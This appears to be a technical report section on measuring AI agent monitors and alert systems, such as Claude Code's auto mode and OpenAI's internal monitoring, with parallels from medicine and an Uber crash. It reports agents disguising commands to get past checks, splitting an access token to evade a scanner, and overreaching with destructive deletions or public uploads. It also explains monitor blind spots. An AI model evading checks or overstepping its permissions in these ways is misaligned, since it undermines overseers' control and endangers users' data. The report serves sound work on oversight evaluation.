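In a silent run, the monitor scores requests from people using the agent for their own purposes. These requests give the agent fewer signs that it is being tested, and the team doesn't have to guess what users will ask. Existing protections should stay on because the new monitor won't stop anything. If the model is not yet public, the team's own staff can be the first users.

Silent running, the method used in Anthropic's shadow deployment, measures the number of alerts well but the number of misses badly. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests a day, of which one is unsafe, and the monitor catches 90% of unsafe requests and flags 1% of safe ones. Four weeks produce about 2,800 alerts, of which about 25 are correct. Reviewers can read them all and calculate the precision. The three or so missed requests are among the 277,000 that raised no alert, and a random sample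 of 3,000 of those would contain none of them about 97% of the time. Finding no unsafe requests in the sample is weak evidence that the monitor works, because the same result would occur about 74% of the time even if the monitor had caught nothing.

The team therefore has to estimate the miss rate mainly from known unsafe cases. It can add recordings of these cases to the silent stream to check that the live software still catches what the monitor caught in the locked test. This would reveal faults such as missing tool results or a different prompt format, the kind of mismatch that spoiled the forecast for calculator hacking.

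A one-week silent run is probably too short. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The team should also record whether each score arrived before the action finished, since late scores don't affect a silent run but would come too late to block an action.

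Some effects appear only when alerts interrupt requests. A blocked agent may try another route, and a user may learn to approve everything. For actions that are easy to undo, the team can interrupt a random half of the flagged requests and only record the rest, then compare the outcomes.

### Criteria for release

Every sensible criterion combines a measurement with a judgement about how good the measurement has to be.

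| Requirement | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| The calibration set supports the threshold | Number of independent safe tasks | The false alarm limit and the level of confidence |
| False alarms stay within the limit on new tasks | The rate overall and for each main type of task | Which types of task to check separately |
| The monitor catches enough unsafe cases | Detection at the locked threshold | The minimum, and whether the cases resemble real ones |
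| It improves on a cheaper monitor | Detection by rules or a text classifier at the same limit | How much improvement is worth the extra cost |
| Reviewers can handle the alerts | Alerts per day and precision in the silent run | How many alerts a person can read with care |
| Scores arrive in time | Share of actions that finished before their score arrived | Whether to hold an action when its score is late |
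| Test results carry over to real use | Behaviour with and without a stated test purpose, and in replayed conversations | How far to discount the detection rate |

The minimum detection rate deserves the most thought. Gao used 80% for that project and does not offer it as a general standard. A team that adopts it needs enough unsafe cases to show that the monitor meets it. With 40 cases, the monitor has to catch at least 37 for the team to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 80%.

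How much to discount the detection rate because the agent may recognise that it is being tested is almost entirely a matter of judgement. If the agent's unsafe rate changes greatly when the prompt states the purpose of the test, a cautious team would give little weight to its good behaviour in tests and rely on the cases the team wrote itself and on the silent run.

A pass also applies only to the agent in the trial. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than the team expected. A new model therefore needs a new locked test and a new silent run, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

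A monitor that fails the detection requirement may still be worth releasing in a smaller role. If it catches 64% of dangerous deletions with few false alarms, it is a useful addition to an agent that already asks for confirmation before deleting anything. It would not justify removing that step, because the 36% of dangerous deletions it misses would then go ahead with no warning.

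## Records from alert systems in live use

Operators of a live monitor can review its alerts, count the interruptions and collect complaints. But nobody labels live decisions in advance, so these records tend to cover false alarms much better than misses. One of the fullest public records is for the coding agent Claude Code.

### How auto mode handles an action

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Auto mode replaces most of those requests with automatic checks, which Anthropic describes in order:

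1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once. Users can add rules of their own, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a language model. It gives a one-word verdict, block or allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
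4. If the verdict is to block, the model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. A blocked action doesn't run. The agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The monitoring model reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve a deletion. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

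The monitor returns no score, so a sentence in its prompt in effect serves as the threshold. Anthropic can reword that sentence to make the monitor more or less cautious, but nobody can calculate from the wording how much weight false alarms are given relative to missed problems, as they could from a cutoff of 0.95.

### What 52 dangerous actions can settle

Anthropic measured the first check alone, then both checks together.

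| Test cases | Error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check reads only what the first one flagged, so it can remove alerts but never add any. Misses therefore couldn't fall, and 52 cases are too few to estimate precisely how much they rose. A miss rate of 17% is nine cases out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't match a whole number of cases out of 52, since it falls between three and four, and Anthropic doesn't explain it.

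Anthropic drew the 52 cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the set excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed. If those actions are also harder for the monitor to catch, the real miss rate is higher than 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but every version it tried did more harm than good. At least for this monitor, judging what a user has authorised seems harder than recognising that deleting a branch is dangerous.

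The value of the second check depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose a false block costs 5, the same as a review in the earlier examples, and a missed dangerous action costs 500. If the measured rates are taken at face value, the second check lowers the total cost when fewer than about 1 in 130 actions are dangerous. If a miss costs 50,000, the limit is about 1 in 13,000. That limit is low enough that a team should find out how often its agent overreaches before adding the check.

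Step 5 keeps most false alarms from causing much disruption, because the agent usually finds another route without interrupting anyone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include at least one block, and cites this as evidence that the monitor is useful. But that figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false ones. False alarms alone could produce it, since at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of a false block if errors are independent.

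Individual cases are better evidence that some blocks are right. Inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of one or more software containers) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public site.

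Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude plans in August 2026. Before that, Apollo Research had inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the revised monitor on attacks it had not shared. The monitor caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

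The 7% does not replace the 17%, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the 52 real cases were mostly the work of an agent trying too hard to be helpful. The 17% was measured before the changes, so the current rate on real overreach may be lower.

In a separate test of hijacking, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This result provides little evidence about how well the monitor works, because the models already resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own. With auto mode off, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

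### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, only from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

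Harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found that the rate was lower for auto mode sessions at every level of severity.

Anthropic's percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the pipeline flags. Two equally dangerous modes could produce the same percentages. For example, each mode might produce 63 seriously harmful sessions in every 100,000, all of which the pipeline flags. If it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of the flagged sessions would be seriously harmful. If it flagged 2,625 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because it tends to flag blocked commands, only 2.4% would be.

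The bias could also be in the opposite direction, which would make auto mode's real advantage larger. To find out, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions each mode had and how many were flagged, and grade a random sample of the sessions that the pipeline did not flag. Even then, the comparison could be skewed because people who choose auto mode may give the agent different work. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers, covered in the next section, avoids both problems because it compares people and the monitor on the same commands.

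### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. By March 2026, the system covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each conversation in full, including the agent's reasoning and everything the agent had read. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Over tens of millions of agent sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top level. For example, agents had disguised commands to get past other checks and tried to upload files to the public internet.

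The absence of top-level alerts is encouraging only to the extent that the monitor would have detected a serious case. If n independent sessions produce no alert and the monitor detects a share d of serious cases, the true rate of serious cases is below about 3 / (nd) with 95% confidence. The value of d can't be inferred from the number of sessions. With 20 million sessions, the upper limit is one in 6 million if the monitor detects 90% of serious cases and one in 670,000 if it detects 10%, and there is no limit if it detects none.

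OpenAI's evidence on d in March was that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported independently, as well as cases they had not reported. This is a valid check, but it is easy to pass because employees are likely to report the obvious cases.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with more layers. Activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI now also monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. It tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system.

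*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), written for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July 2026. OpenAI has since said that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026), but METR has not evaluated that claim.

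Past incidents can also serve as test cases. After a model split an access token in two to get it past a scanner, OpenAI built the monitor that reads whole sequences of actions, then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. A replay like this is a good way to check that an old failure won't recur unnoticed, but it can only include failures that somebody has already found.

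### Alerts for outside developers

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can receive alerts too, but coverage depends on which interface they use. OpenAI distinguishes three cases.

| Interface | Monitored | Automatic stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a mechanism that links successive requests | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without one | Yes | No, alerts only |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

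The system can block the next step only if it recognises that a new request continues an earlier conversation. Linking mechanisms such as saved reasoning let it do this. A developer who uses the Chat Completions API will see no alerts from this system however the agent behaves, although other safety checks still apply.

OpenAI sends the "safety.alert.created" notice to an address the developer has registered, and the developer's software then fetches the alert. OpenAI's reference page, *Safety*, lists ten fields in the alert. One gives the category, which is a potentially unintended data transfer, data access or destructive activity, or "other". Most of the rest identify the model, the request and the time. The alert may also include a reason, but this is a standard description of the category.

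None of the ten fields is a confidence score or a severity level, so a developer can't raise a threshold to get fewer false alarms or sort alerts by certainty. The nearest substitute is to record whether each alert was correct and calculate precision for each category. If 40% of alerts about destructive activity are correct and 5% of those about data access are, reviewers can start with destructive activity. A developer with few alerts will need a long time to get reliable figures.

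When the "request_paused" field is true, OpenAI has registered a block, but this doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. The agent may also have completed a deletion before the monitor flags it. OpenAI advises developers to halt further actions, avoid retrying automatically, and have someone compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. It also recommends human approval for consequential actions, the only one of these measures that takes effect before any damage is done.

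The alerts are an incomplete history because records can be missing or inaccessible. Developers who want to study their agent's failures therefore have to keep their own logs.

### Three labels in breast cancer screening

Medicine has much better live records, because hospitals eventually learn who had the disease. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reports the largest study of this kind, PRAIM. The study covered 463,094 women who had mammograms at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists used AI support for 260,739 of them.

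The software makes a prediction only when it is confident, so it marks some scans normal and leaves uncertain ones unmarked. If a radiologist judges a scan normal but the software rates it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompts a second look. These three outcomes roughly match safe, unknown and unsafe in the terms used here, except that radiologists still read every scan, including those marked normal.

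More than half of the scans received the normal label. The safety net appeared on about 1.5% of the scans in the AI group and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 20 alerts. Each alert was for a scan that a radiologist had been about to pass. The 5% precision is several times the cancer rate among all the women screened, though most software developers would find that many false alerts annoying.

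Radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The 204 diagnoses from the safety net come to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the safety net could account for most of the difference in cancers found, although a second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

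The study's weakness is that it did not assign scans at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI support, and they may have chosen it more often for certain kinds of scan, or when they had more time. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, but they could adjust only for recorded differences. The study also allowed software updates, as any real rollout would, so the results describe a series of versions rather than one fixed monitor with one threshold.

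A higher detection rate doesn't show the miss rate either, because cancers that both the radiologists and the software overlooked appear only later, when a woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated a Google system on 115,973 past British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. Of the cancers found by the end of that period, the software had flagged 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%. Without the follow-up, many of the missed cancers would have counted as correct decisions to do nothing.

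In the same study, the software then ran at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed resetting. This happened in the same kind of screening programme, with a threshold based on a large set of past cases, so a team moving to a less familiar setting should expect to reset its threshold too.

### Thresholds for each model in content screening

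Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, classifies accounts as risky, borderline or benign. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model that the company trained on about 100 of its own rules. The model returns only a label, and the confidence score is the probability it gives to the label's first token. When two labels begin with the same token, the score is the probability of the first token that differs.

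The company fits thresholds to each model's own scores and never transfers them to another model. Wu and colleagues compared SIRF with a model that started from the same version and had the same final training, but lacked the extra training on the rules. The average score was 0.814 for SIRF and 0.788 for the other model, so under a shared cutoff the two would act on different numbers of accounts, with different error rates.

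They tested both models on 1,000 accounts, of which 596 were risky. The table gives the share of each kind of account that a model could label automatically while keeping a required share of those labels correct.

| Kind of account | Labels that must be correct | SIRF | Without the training on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 90% | 84.7% | 83.4% |
| Risky | 95% | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| Benign | 90% | 54.5% | 46.8% |
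| Benign | 95% | 20.1% | 27.3% |

Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.5% for SIRF and 84.0% for the other model, so it did not reflect the 15-point gap in the second row or SIRF's worse results on benign accounts at the stricter setting. Small changes to the prompt can also matter at that setting. When Wu and colleagues shortened the prompt by 13%, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but the 71.3% figure fell to 66.9%. A team that edits its monitor's prompt should therefore measure again at the cutoff it uses.

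The researchers chose the thresholds on the same 1,000 accounts, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. But the threshold for risky accounts still worked well on a separate set of 4,638 accounts, where 95.7% of SIRF's risky labels were correct.

A subtler problem is that the answers treated as correct were the platform's own final decisions, plus a random human re-check. If the platform wrongly penalised someone and no re-check caught it, a model that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct.

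In live use, SIRF reviews the decisions of a simpler model, and Wu and colleagues report that it recovers 20% more wrongly penalised cases. In the related task of freezing accounts, it cut wrongful penalties by about 70%. Both results concern false alarms. These are easier to discover than missed scams, because a person who wrongly loses an account has good reason to appeal, while a scammer will not report that the monitor missed them.

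### Finding failures that raised no alert

Users can unintentionally reveal some of the missing failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's search of past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. OpenAI used a language model to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to assess whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change. The model rated each problem's severity from 0 to 7, and similar problems were grouped for people to study.

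One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or entire rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted the rows, and the user lost all the data. A monitor reading the code beforehand might well have approved it, because deleting rows was a reasonable interpretation of the request. The user's annoyed reply revealed the failure.

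Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. They are a good place to look for violations, but most violations are probably in other conversations. For example, if the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation compared with 1% of the rest, searching only the conversations that got worse would cover about 18% of all violations.

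The method also works only when someone in the conversation is unhappy. If an agent deletes a colleague's branch, the user may be satisfied, and the colleague's complaint will be in an email that no monitor reads.

The severity scores matched experts' ratings more closely when the judging model was more capable. Sheahan measured this on a test set with a higher proportion of problem cases than real traffic, so a smaller share of flags will be correct in real use.

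A second source of reports can be used to estimate how many failures nobody has found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Suppose a monitor finds 80 real failures and users report 30, with 20 in both groups. The monitor caught 20 of the 30 that users reported, or two-thirds. If it caught two-thirds of all failures, there were 120 in total. The monitor missed 40 of these, and users reported 10 of those 40, so 30 remain unfound.

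The estimate assumes that the two sources find failures independently. But an obvious failure is likely to prompt both an alert and a complaint, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate of undiscovered failures too low. In an extreme case, OpenAI's internal monitor flagged everything that employees had reported, so this method would estimate that the monitor missed nothing, which is not credible.

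Checking some unflagged decisions at random avoids the assumption, but takes a lot of reviewers' time when failures are rare. A confidence score can help reviewers find more failures with the same number of checks. Suppose a monitor leaves 10,000 decisions unflagged. The 500 nearest the threshold contain 20 unsafe decisions, and the other 9,500 contain five. A random sample of 500 would find about one unsafe decision. Taking 250 from each group would find about ten, and the team could still estimate the total by weighting each group by its size. The sample from the larger group will usually find nothing, so the team learns little about the failures that the monitor scored as clearly safe. If a monitor answers only yes or no, as auto mode does, the team can't tell which decisions were close to the threshold.

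When a monitor blocks an action, the record can't show what the action would have done. After a blocked deletion, for example, nobody finds out whether the user would have missed the files. A team can't let flagged actions run on a production database to find out, so the false alarm rate there depends on a reviewer's opinion of what the user wanted.

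## Studies of the people who receive alerts

The value of a gate that defers decisions to people depends on how often they answer correctly. The cost calculations first assumed a reviewer who is always right, then one who approves 10% of unsafe decisions. In a controlled study by Anthropic, people supervising a coding agent approved 86% of unsafe decisions.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

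Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was measuring.

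Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, the automatic check covered in the previous section, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The software developer Simon Willison points out on his blog that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the commands. Adding a human check on everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%, because testers caught just six of the 116 commands it missed.

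Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue within the session seems to explain this drop, but it can't explain most of the misses. If every tester had kept to the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved 874. Perhaps the testers had learned to click through prompts long before the study, or many of them didn't recognise the danger.

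The decline is also less certain than the average because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The 17% and the 5% therefore come from different groups, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

The artificial setting could bias the result either way. Testers had no files of their own at risk, which might have made them careless, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study barely tested judgments about whether the user consented, which are the hardest for auto mode. Anthropic published no figure for how often testers blocked safe commands, and a tester who rejected every command would have scored 100%.

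Anthropic sells the product that did best in the comparison, and a company can favour its own monitor by choosing commands that the monitor handles well. An independent repeat with published commands would be useful. Still, a gap of 75 points is far too wide to be due to chance, and only a large bias could reverse it. The 13.6% figure is much less reliable as an estimate for engineers working on their own systems.

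If it did apply to them, human review would rarely be worthwhile. At the costs used in the earlier examples, a perfect reviewer is worth consulting on scores from 0.10 to 0.99. A reviewer who approves 86% of unsafe actions and never blocks a safe one is worth consulting only on scores from about 0.91 to 0.93. If that reviewer also blocks 3% of safe actions, they are not worth consulting at any score.

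### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without asking. About 5% of users allowed any shell command at all, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

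The approval rate alone doesn't show that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign of this. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. The controlled study makes the reflex plausible because the right answer was known.

The same caution applies to the 39% for plans. A user might dislike many of the choices in a plan even if none are dangerous, and rejecting a plan usually means only that the agent has to revise it. Plans also appear less often than commands, are written in ordinary language, and arrive before the agent has done the work. Any of these differences could explain why people push back more, and the field data don't show which ones do. Planting seriously flawed plans, as the study did with commands, would show whether people read plans more carefully.

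Asking about larger units may still be reasonable. A user can check "Delete these 14 remote branches" when the branch names are listed. A command containing a search pattern is much harder to check, because the user has to work out which branches match.

A monitor can also reduce the number of questions the user gets. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, one of them dangerous. At auto mode's measured rates of 0.4% for false alarms and 17% for misses, asking only about flagged commands would produce about five prompts instead of 1,000, and roughly one in six would be correct. People may well pay more attention to these prompts, but the tester study doesn't establish that, since its testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

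### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for much longer. Prescribing software warns doctors about drugs that interact badly. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

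Overriding an alert is often the right decision, because the doctor may already know about the drug interaction and have a plan for it. Estimates of how many alerts clinicians overrode inappropriately ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range to be of much use. The reasons doctors enter don't help either. "Will monitor" is among the most common, and it could describe a sound clinical plan or be entered only to close the alert quickly.

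Evidence on patients is even scarcer. Only five of the 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes. Another review, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched for controlled studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 and included eight.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that a high override rate doesn't establish fatigue. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, only one stated how it measured fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

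Doctors may dismiss alerts because they are worn down by them or because they underestimate the danger, and the two problems have different remedies. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. Doctors worn down by alerts would presumably dismiss every kind at a similar rate, so these doctors may instead have underestimated drug interactions. If so, making the severity clearer could work better than sending fewer alerts, which could hide dangerous interactions.

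Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline, after allowing for other causes. The tester study comes fairly close to this, except that it compares different people. A company could run its own version by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request. The company would need about 100 planted requests early in sessions and another 100 late in them to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%.

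### The Epic sepsis model

Doctors can also have good reason to distrust an alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, with an AUROC of 0.63. About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and in some of those the alert added little because clinicians had already started treatment. Only 183 of the stays with an alert, or one in 38, involved sepsis patients who hadn't received timely antibiotics.

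Epic had reported much better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the gap to different definitions of when sepsis begins. The researcher says Epic's definition, which is based on billing codes, is imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Those results describe a model that Epic has since replaced with version 2, released in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, organisations with a combined 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

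In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Version 2 of the model had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Michigan took part in both validations.

| At Michigan | Original model, 2018–2019 | Version 2, 2024–2025 |
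|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% |
| Alert precision | 12% | 13% |

The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, and Wong and colleagues chose the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At face value, the better model catches nearly twice the share of cases, but a nurse who answers its alerts would hardly notice the improvement, because seven in eight alerts are still false. Precision at the other three systems was 20% to 26%.

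The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, version 2 caught about 42% of all cases.

Wong and colleagues also found that staff would have to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the number of alerts considerably, but precision stayed low. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The study wasn't designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

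### A warning 0.2 seconds before impact

Designers can reduce false alarms by making the system wait until it is more certain, but a crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that waiting can be dangerous. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did.

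| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path; the car plans to steer around it |
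| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends and an alert sounds |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road.

Uber built in the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. For one second after detecting an emergency, the system held off braking while it checked the hazard. The safety driver was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the system didn't alert her when the second began. By the time that second ended, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, as it was designed to do. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact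 and braked only after it.

Removing the delay would have given the driver 1.2 seconds of warning. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding, so 1.2 seconds might still have been too little. Of the 5.4 seconds between first detection and the alert, 4.4 passed before the system recognised an emergency.

Those changing classifications were a warning sign. In this report's terms, an object that switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown should count as unknown, and the car could have slowed down while the classification was still changing. This rule might have produced many false alarms, but Uber could have estimated how many from its recordings, since its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

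The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted collision system, which Uber switched off during tests because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

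The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB calls this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one.

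Uber later phased out the delay, kept Volvo's system on and restored the second person. It also added a camera that triggers a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The chime prompts the driver to pay attention before there is any hazard, which leaves much more time to react than a collision alert does.

### Showing people the score

An alert can include the monitor's confidence so that the reviewer knows how seriously to take it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that this can improve decisions if the score tracks correctness, because people can then follow the AI when it is likely to be right and overrule it when it isn't. The results on stated confidence showed that this condition is hard to meet.

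People respond slightly to the certainty an AI displays. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict changed neither their confidence nor how much they felt they relied on the AI.

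People can become more confident in their decisions without becoming more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants an AI's answer and then an explanation. They knew that the AI had previously been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%. After the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, although their confidence had risen. If the AI did as well on these tasks as on earlier ones, they would have done much better by copying its answers. The study was small, with about 27 participants judging by its test statistics, but it illustrates that people can rely on an AI too little as well as too much. Participants who were most confident at the start were the least likely to adopt an answer that conflicted with their own.

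This may explain an odd result cited in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025). In survey research from 2022, overstating the AI's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. That makes sense if people were ignoring good advice. But overstating confidence would be a poor policy for safety alerts, because an inflated "95% safe" could persuade a reviewer to approve a command that should be stopped. The same paper describes earlier work in which showing accurate confidence scores helped people trust the AI to the right degree, but wasn't enough to improve the decisions that people and the AI made together.

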